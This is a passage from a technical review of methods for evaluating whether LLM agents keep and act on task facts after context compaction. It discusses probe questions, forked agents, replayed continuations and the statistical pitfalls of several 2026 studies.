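1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The two intervals above imply a factor of about 5.4, so the 4,799 questions carry about as much information as 900 independent ones. With m at 130, a weak correlation, with ρ only about 0.034, is enough to produce this factor. Doubling the number of tasks would narrow the interval by about 29 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for doubling the number of questions per task. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore usually prefer more runs to more questions about each run.

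### Different runs, different exams

Comparing agents is also a problem, because each agent in CTXGAP answers questions about its own run. Xu and colleagues say that these questions are not a shared exam.

Suppose two agents report equally well, so that a reader can recover 20 per cent of the failures and 60 per cent of the other facts from either agent's reports. One agent has a smooth run, and failures make up 10 per cent of its questions. Its reader scores 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 60, or 56 per cent. The other agent struggles, and failures make up 40 per cent of its questions, so its reader scores 44 per cent. The 12-point difference comes from what happened during the runs, although it looks like a difference in reporting.

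Weighting the categories the same for both agents would remove the difference in this example, but not differences within a category, since one agent's failures may be simple typing errors and another's may take a paragraph to explain.

The results are also less certain than one would expect from the number of questions. On 12 tasks run with two models in the same harness, the gap was 52.2 points for HY4-preview and 52.7 for DeepSeek. The interval for the difference runs from −10.9 to 15.4 points, so the similar gaps are weak evidence that the two models report equally well.

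To compare several models on the same questions, evaluators need to give them all the same trace. Each model writes a report on the trace, and readers of each report answer the questions. AMA-Bench similarly gives every memory system the same trajectories. This design compares how well the models report on a run, but it doesn't measure how well each model keeps track of its own work while doing it.

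## Whether a correct answer predicts correct action

Sound questions and fair grading measure which facts an agent can state. Evaluators usually also want to know whether the agent will act on them when it resumes its task.

### Present, stated and used

In the weather run, one test still failed with a timeout of 60 seconds. This fact is present if the agent's context contains the test output or a summary that mentions it. The agent can state the fact if it answers "60" when an evaluator asks which timeout left one test failing. It uses the fact if it avoids going back to 60 seconds without being asked about it.

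Searching the context shows whether a fact is present, and a probe question tests whether the agent can state it. Testing whether the agent uses the fact is harder, because an agent that never goes back to 60 may have had no reason to. A stronger test is to change the fact, keep everything else the same, and check whether the agent's action changes.

Li and colleagues ran this test on customer-service records. They edited one field so that the company's policy required a different tool call. Four models correctly answered every factual question about the 374 edited states, but in 83 matched comparisons they changed the call only 22 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

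### How a question can cue a fact

An agent answering a probe question knows what to look for. If asked which timeout left one test failing, it only has to find the matching lines. While it is working, it may see no mention of that attempt and has to recognise by itself that the attempt is relevant. Psychologists call remembering to do something at the right moment prospective memory. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) applies the term to agents, whose duties affect how they should handle later requests that don't mention those duties.

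A high score can overstate an agent's working knowledge. The forks in CTXGAP answered nearly all the questions correctly, but each question had already identified the relevant fact.

A question can also make an agent work out something it would not have worked out otherwise. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave two small models a file-moving task and told them when a file's lock changed, but not whether the file was now locked. The models could work this out from the full history, which was always in their context. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each command, 1.4 to 2.3 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule against touching locked files, compared with 22.8 per cent when it did not reason. Giving the model an accurate table of the locks did not reproduce the benefit of its own reasoning.

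If a fork reasons before answering but the running agent acts without reasoning, the fork may report a lock state that the running agent never worked out. The fork therefore needs the same reasoning settings as the running agent.

Li and colleagues measured how much questions affect decisions by having models choose an action in 2,783 recorded states, with and without a list of factual questions in the input. For most of the models that choose without reasoning first, the unanswered questions alone raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points, and the models' own answers added at most 2.1 points. The largest effect of the questions alone was 5.4 points. Some of the smaller effects could be chance, and the test covered only the next decision, but the results suggest that even neutral factual questions can change what an agent does in a live run.

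### Reading and acting on the same state

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tested 17 fast systems that choose an agent's next action from a list in a single pass, without writing any text. For comparison, they also tested GPT-6.1, which reasons before choosing. The experiment used 19,663 recorded states, mostly from simulated households, grid worlds and text games, with some from customer service and coding.

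For each state, a system chose the next action and answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded. The system received each question separately, without the other questions or their answers, so the factual questions couldn't cue the action. The table gives the results for JEV (a commercial model), Gemma-4-31B (an open model) and GPT-6.1 as percentages of all states.

| System | All facts right, action right | All facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong |
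|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 66.0 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-6.1 | 84.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 |

For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 per cent of wrong actions occurred in states where the system had answered every factual question correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that strong models' errors come mostly from choosing the wrong action rather than from misreading the state.

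That percentage is easy to misread because these systems usually answer everything correctly. JEV got all the facts right in 83 per cent of states, so if its answers had no relation to its actions, about 83 per cent of its wrong actions would fall in those states. The actual figure was 73 per cent. Correct answers therefore predict correct actions, though not strongly. JEV chose correctly in 79 per cent of the states where it had all the facts right and in 62 per cent of the others. The figures for GPT-6.1 were 90 and 70 per cent.

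In the three simulators, 5 to 42 per cent of a fast system's "wrong" actions were as good as the accepted ones, depending on the system and the simulator. Still, 14 of the fast systems all chose wrongly in the same 141 states despite having every fact right, and chance alone would have produced no such states.

A wrong action after correct answers may also mean that the questions left out a fact the agent needed. Li and colleagues give a condition for ruling this out. Take all the states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ that have the same goal, rules and correct answers, and let G(s) be the set of acceptable actions in state s. The questions are sufficient if

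G(s₁) ∩ G(s₂) ∩ … ∩ G(sₙ) ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one action is acceptable in all of them. If no such action exists, even perfect answers can't determine what to do.

They then generated 1,200 states that meet this condition. Each has four rules in order of priority, and the agent must apply the first one that fits. JEV answered the questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly, and it always chose correctly when it received only a list of the facts. When it received the full trace, it chose correctly 79.1 per cent of the time. In half of its 251 errors, it applied a later rule when an earlier one also fitted, and in most of the others it acted on a true but irrelevant fact. Gemma chose correctly from the full trace 99.1 per cent of the time.

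GPT-6.1 scored 92.8 per cent from the trace, and it had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. Most of the errors were misreadings, which factual questions can detect. Probe questions may therefore predict the actions of reasoning agents better than those of the fast systems, although this evidence comes from one model on one type of task.

### About 26 questions for each household state

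To find out what their ordinary questions had missed, Li and colleagues wrote a fuller set for 644 states from ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks. A program worked out the answers from the task sentence, the first description of the room and the trace, using the simulator's fixed phrases, such as "You pick up". It produced about 26 questions per state:

- where the agent is and what it is holding;
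- where it last saw each object that the task still needs;
- whether it has already cleaned, heated or cooled the object it is holding;
- how many of the required objects are in place;
- whether it has visited each container or surface;
- what kind of step should come next, such as searching, fetching or placing an object.

About 22 of the 26 questions per state were about visited places (14,104 in total), so an average over all the questions would mostly measure performance on those. The question about the next step isn't a probe question, because its answer is not in the trace. Li and colleagues took its answer from the type of the correct next action.

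JEV answered 99.7 per cent of the questions about visited places correctly and 96.9 per cent of those about where it had last seen needed objects, yet it chose the correct action in only 71.6 per cent of the states. Supplying all the correct facts raised this by 5.3 percentage points, while supplying the correct next step raised it by 16.3. The comparison favours the next step, which is derived from the correct action and so reveals part of the answer. Wrong answers also don't explain all of JEV's mistakes, since in 37 per cent of its 183 wrong decisions it had answered every question correctly, including the one about the next step.

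GPT-6.1 had the opposite pattern, naming the next step correctly in only 35.2 per cent of the states but acting correctly in 95.3 per cent. An agent can therefore also act well without giving the expected answer.

Extra facts sometimes reduced accuracy. In states where the agent had seen one needed object but not another, Gemma's accuracy fell from 65.9 to 34.1 per cent when it received the correct facts. The list of unvisited places led Gemma to search when it should have fetched the object it had already seen.

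Li and colleagues tested single decisions on recorded histories, so no system could detect a mistake and recover. In ALFWorld, 86 to 90 per cent of the mistakes would have added at most one step.

### Saying that a step is done, then repeating it

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an agent manages a project and must carry out each step once, when the user asks. Sometimes the user mentions a finished step again and gives a new work-order number. The agent should then confirm that the step is done and not book it again. It books a step by writing a line with the step's code and the new number.

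Zhang and colleagues replayed 227 of these moments with Qwen3.6-35B. The model booked the finished step again in 103 of them, and in 58 of those it had first written that the step was already done.

These 58 cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model may have meant the line to refer to the finished work. When booking required a real tool call, the same model repeated the step in 2 per cent of replies, compared with 47 per cent in the text version. Zhang and colleagues accept that the text version overstates the problem. The statements also came from the model's own replies, not from answers on a separate fork.

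The larger Qwen3-235B repeated finished steps for a different reason. In 42 of its 52 repetitions, it checked that the earlier steps were complete and went ahead without ever mentioning that the current step was also done. An accurate checklist in the user's message cut its repetition rate from 21 to 10 per cent, and an explicit instruction not to redo the step cut it to 1 per cent.

The wording of the user's message also affected how often the model made the mistake. The rate fell to 16 per cent when the user asked where the step stood instead of requesting it, but rose to 35 per cent when the user asked the model to confirm that the step "has been taken care of".

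### Restoring a saved state and letting the agent continue

An evaluator can restore a checkpoint, replace the context with a compacted version and let the agent continue instead of asking it questions. This tests whether the agent can carry out a plan, not just state one in response to Factory's question "What should we do next?" The evaluator needs a copy of the workspace as well as the context.

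In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method on 200 tasks: 79 web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks. They kept only tasks that an agent had solved in all three trial runs. They cut one successful run of each task at 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its length and had the model being tested compress the earlier history to about a tenth of its size. The original agent then continued from the saved environment. It could take no more actions than remained in the successful run after the cut.

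Averaged over 12 compacting models, the agent completed 56.7 per cent of the tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.5 per cent.

Compaction explains only part of the missing 43.3 points, because the trial runs set the baseline too high. The tasks were selected because the agent passed them in all three trials, but a task it normally solves 90 per cent of the time has a 73 per cent chance of meeting that standard (0.9³), so the selected tasks would not all succeed again even with the full history. The limit on actions is also strict, since it allows only as many as one successful run needed. Continuations with the full history and the same limit would be a better baseline. The comparison between compacting models is sounder because they all faced the same tasks and limits.

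The workspace made a large difference. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed from each starting point.

| Starting point | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original files, no history | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Coding, saved files, no history | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding, saved files and compacted history | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Web search, compacted history | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |

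At the earliest cut, the coding agent did about as well with no history as with a compacted one. Each coding column covers about 32 tasks, so the 2.7-point difference amounts to less than one task. In later cuts the compacted history helped, presumably because it included information missing from the files, such as rejected approaches. Web searches leave little in the workspace, and their success rate fell as the agent had to rely on the summary for more of the evidence.

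Chen and colleagues also compared the summaries in failed runs with the original histories. When a summary left out something critical, the agent repeated completed work 18.2 points more often than in other failed runs. Other summaries presented a tentative finding as settled, and this error was more common in runs that ended early than in runs that used up their actions. These are associations within failed runs, so they don't prove that a particular error caused a failure.

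### Paired replays of 590 compactions

*Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) uses a more direct control. It reanalyses TRACE, a public collection of replays unrelated to Hagar's logger of the same name. TRACE covers 590 compactions in 275 runs on AppWorld. For each compaction, a program re-executes the agent's earlier code to rebuild the environment. The agent then continues from that point several times with the context from before the compaction and several times with the summary, taking up to five actions each time.

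The outcome is the number of actions that fail or repeat an earlier call. Over the first three actions, compaction added an average of 0.35 such actions, and the number rose at 344 of the 590 points. First compactions did more harm than later ones.

In one run, an agent was reading payment requests in a payment app. In five replays with the earlier context, none of its first three actions failed or repeated a call. With the summary, four of five replays hit an error because variables that the summary described no longer existed, and the agent fetched the same data again. A reader of that summary might have correctly answered a question about the variables, but the agent's code would still have failed.

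Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to predict harmful compactions from the agent's earlier behaviour, but mostly couldn't. Their best simple rule would have prevented 21 per cent of the harmful compactions while allowing 84 per cent of all compactions. Blocking the same number at random would have prevented about 16 per cent of the harmful ones.

Noise in the replays accounts for some of this. When the researchers split the replays at each point in half, the effects measured in the two halves had a correlation of only 0.40. The corpus also covers a single agent model with a very small context window of 4,096 tokens. Five actions are too few to show whether the agent later recovered.

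### Extra work behind an unchanged success rate

Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, measured the extra work an agent does after losing information. Agents worked on planning tasks for up to 24 turns, with either their full history or a fifth of it containing only recent turns. Liu distinguished tool calls that fetch information from those that carry out the task.

Compression increased fetching calls in all six combinations of three models and two types of task, while task calls stayed roughly the same. Five of the six increases were statistically significant. GPT-5.5's fetching calls tripled from 21.0 to 63.9 per task, while its completion rate went from 80 to 85 per cent. None of the six changes in completion was significant, but this doesn't show that compression had no effect on completion. For DeepSeek's model, completion fell significantly when Liu kept only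 a tenth of the history.

Liu then restored the missing information, which removed about half of the extra fetching. A summary that preserved the facts avoided most of the extra fetching at the same level of compression. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between forgetting and fetching, because Liu changed the information the agent had and its behaviour changed as a result.

How much forgetting harms an agent depends on how easily it can recover the lost information. Forgetting did no harm in ALFWorld, where the agent could see the relevant information again by looking around.

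### What each method can find

Continuations measure what the agent actually does, including its use of files and tools. A fork that answers from its context alone can fail a question about a setting that the working agent would look up. Wrong answers about facts that appear only in the conversation are therefore more worrying than wrong answers about files.

Running continuations also takes a lot of compute. CompAct-Bench needed three continuations for each of 200 tasks with each of 12 compacting models, 7,200 in total. The 590 paired replays took about 4,640 short runs, and their results were still noisy. Asking questions takes far less compute, as the timings in AMA-Bench show, and an evaluator can repeat them until the noise in the replies is small.

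Having an agent continue its task tests only the facts that matter in that continuation. Suppose a user forbids the deletion of old backups, and a summary omits the rule. The agent may succeed in 100 continuations because none involves a backup, then delete an old backup in a later task. Asking the agent about the rule would reveal the omission immediately.

This supports a common defence of probe questions, that they locate losses that task success doesn't reveal. In the study by Salle and colleagues, for example, rules vanished from summaries but scores barely changed. The defence is strongest against evaluations that record only success, though. Liu found a hidden loss by counting tool calls, without asking the agent anything. Questions can also identify the missing fact, which a count of extra calls can't do.

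The defence doesn't justify using a question score to predict performance, since an agent can recover some facts it has lost and ignore some that it states correctly.

### A pairing that supports a causal claim

An evaluator can use questions to find a fact the agent has lost, and continuations to test whether losing it changed what the agent did.

Suppose an agent downgraded a library, saw the build fail and undid the change, and the harness later compacted its context. The evaluator asks forks about the failed downgrade, and they answer correctly with the full context but not with the compacted one. The evaluator then discards the forks and runs fresh continuations from the same saved state, half with the full context and half with the compacted one. Within each half, some continuations get an added sentence about the failed downgrade, and the rest get an irrelevant sentence of the same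 length. The table shows invented results for how many continuations out of 100 have the agent try the downgrade again.

| Context | Irrelevant sentence added | Sentence about the failure added |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 | 10 |
| Compacted | 40 | 10 |

Adding a sentence that states the missing fact at the end of the compacted context prevents 30 repetitions per 100 runs. Part of that effect may come from the sentence's prominent position. The full context already contains the fact, so adding the sentence there measures the effect of prominence, and it prevents only five repetitions per 100 runs. If prominence matters equally in both contexts, the fact's absence causes an estimated 25 repetitions per 100 runs. With 100 runs in each condition, the 95 per cent interval for this estimate is about 10 to 40.

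Reminders can help even when nothing is missing from the context. When Li and colleagues repeated the relevant facts after a trace that already contained them, JEV's accuracy on the generated states rose from 79.1 to 97.4 per cent. Without this full-context control, an evaluator could mistake the benefit of a reminder for proof that compaction had lost the fact.
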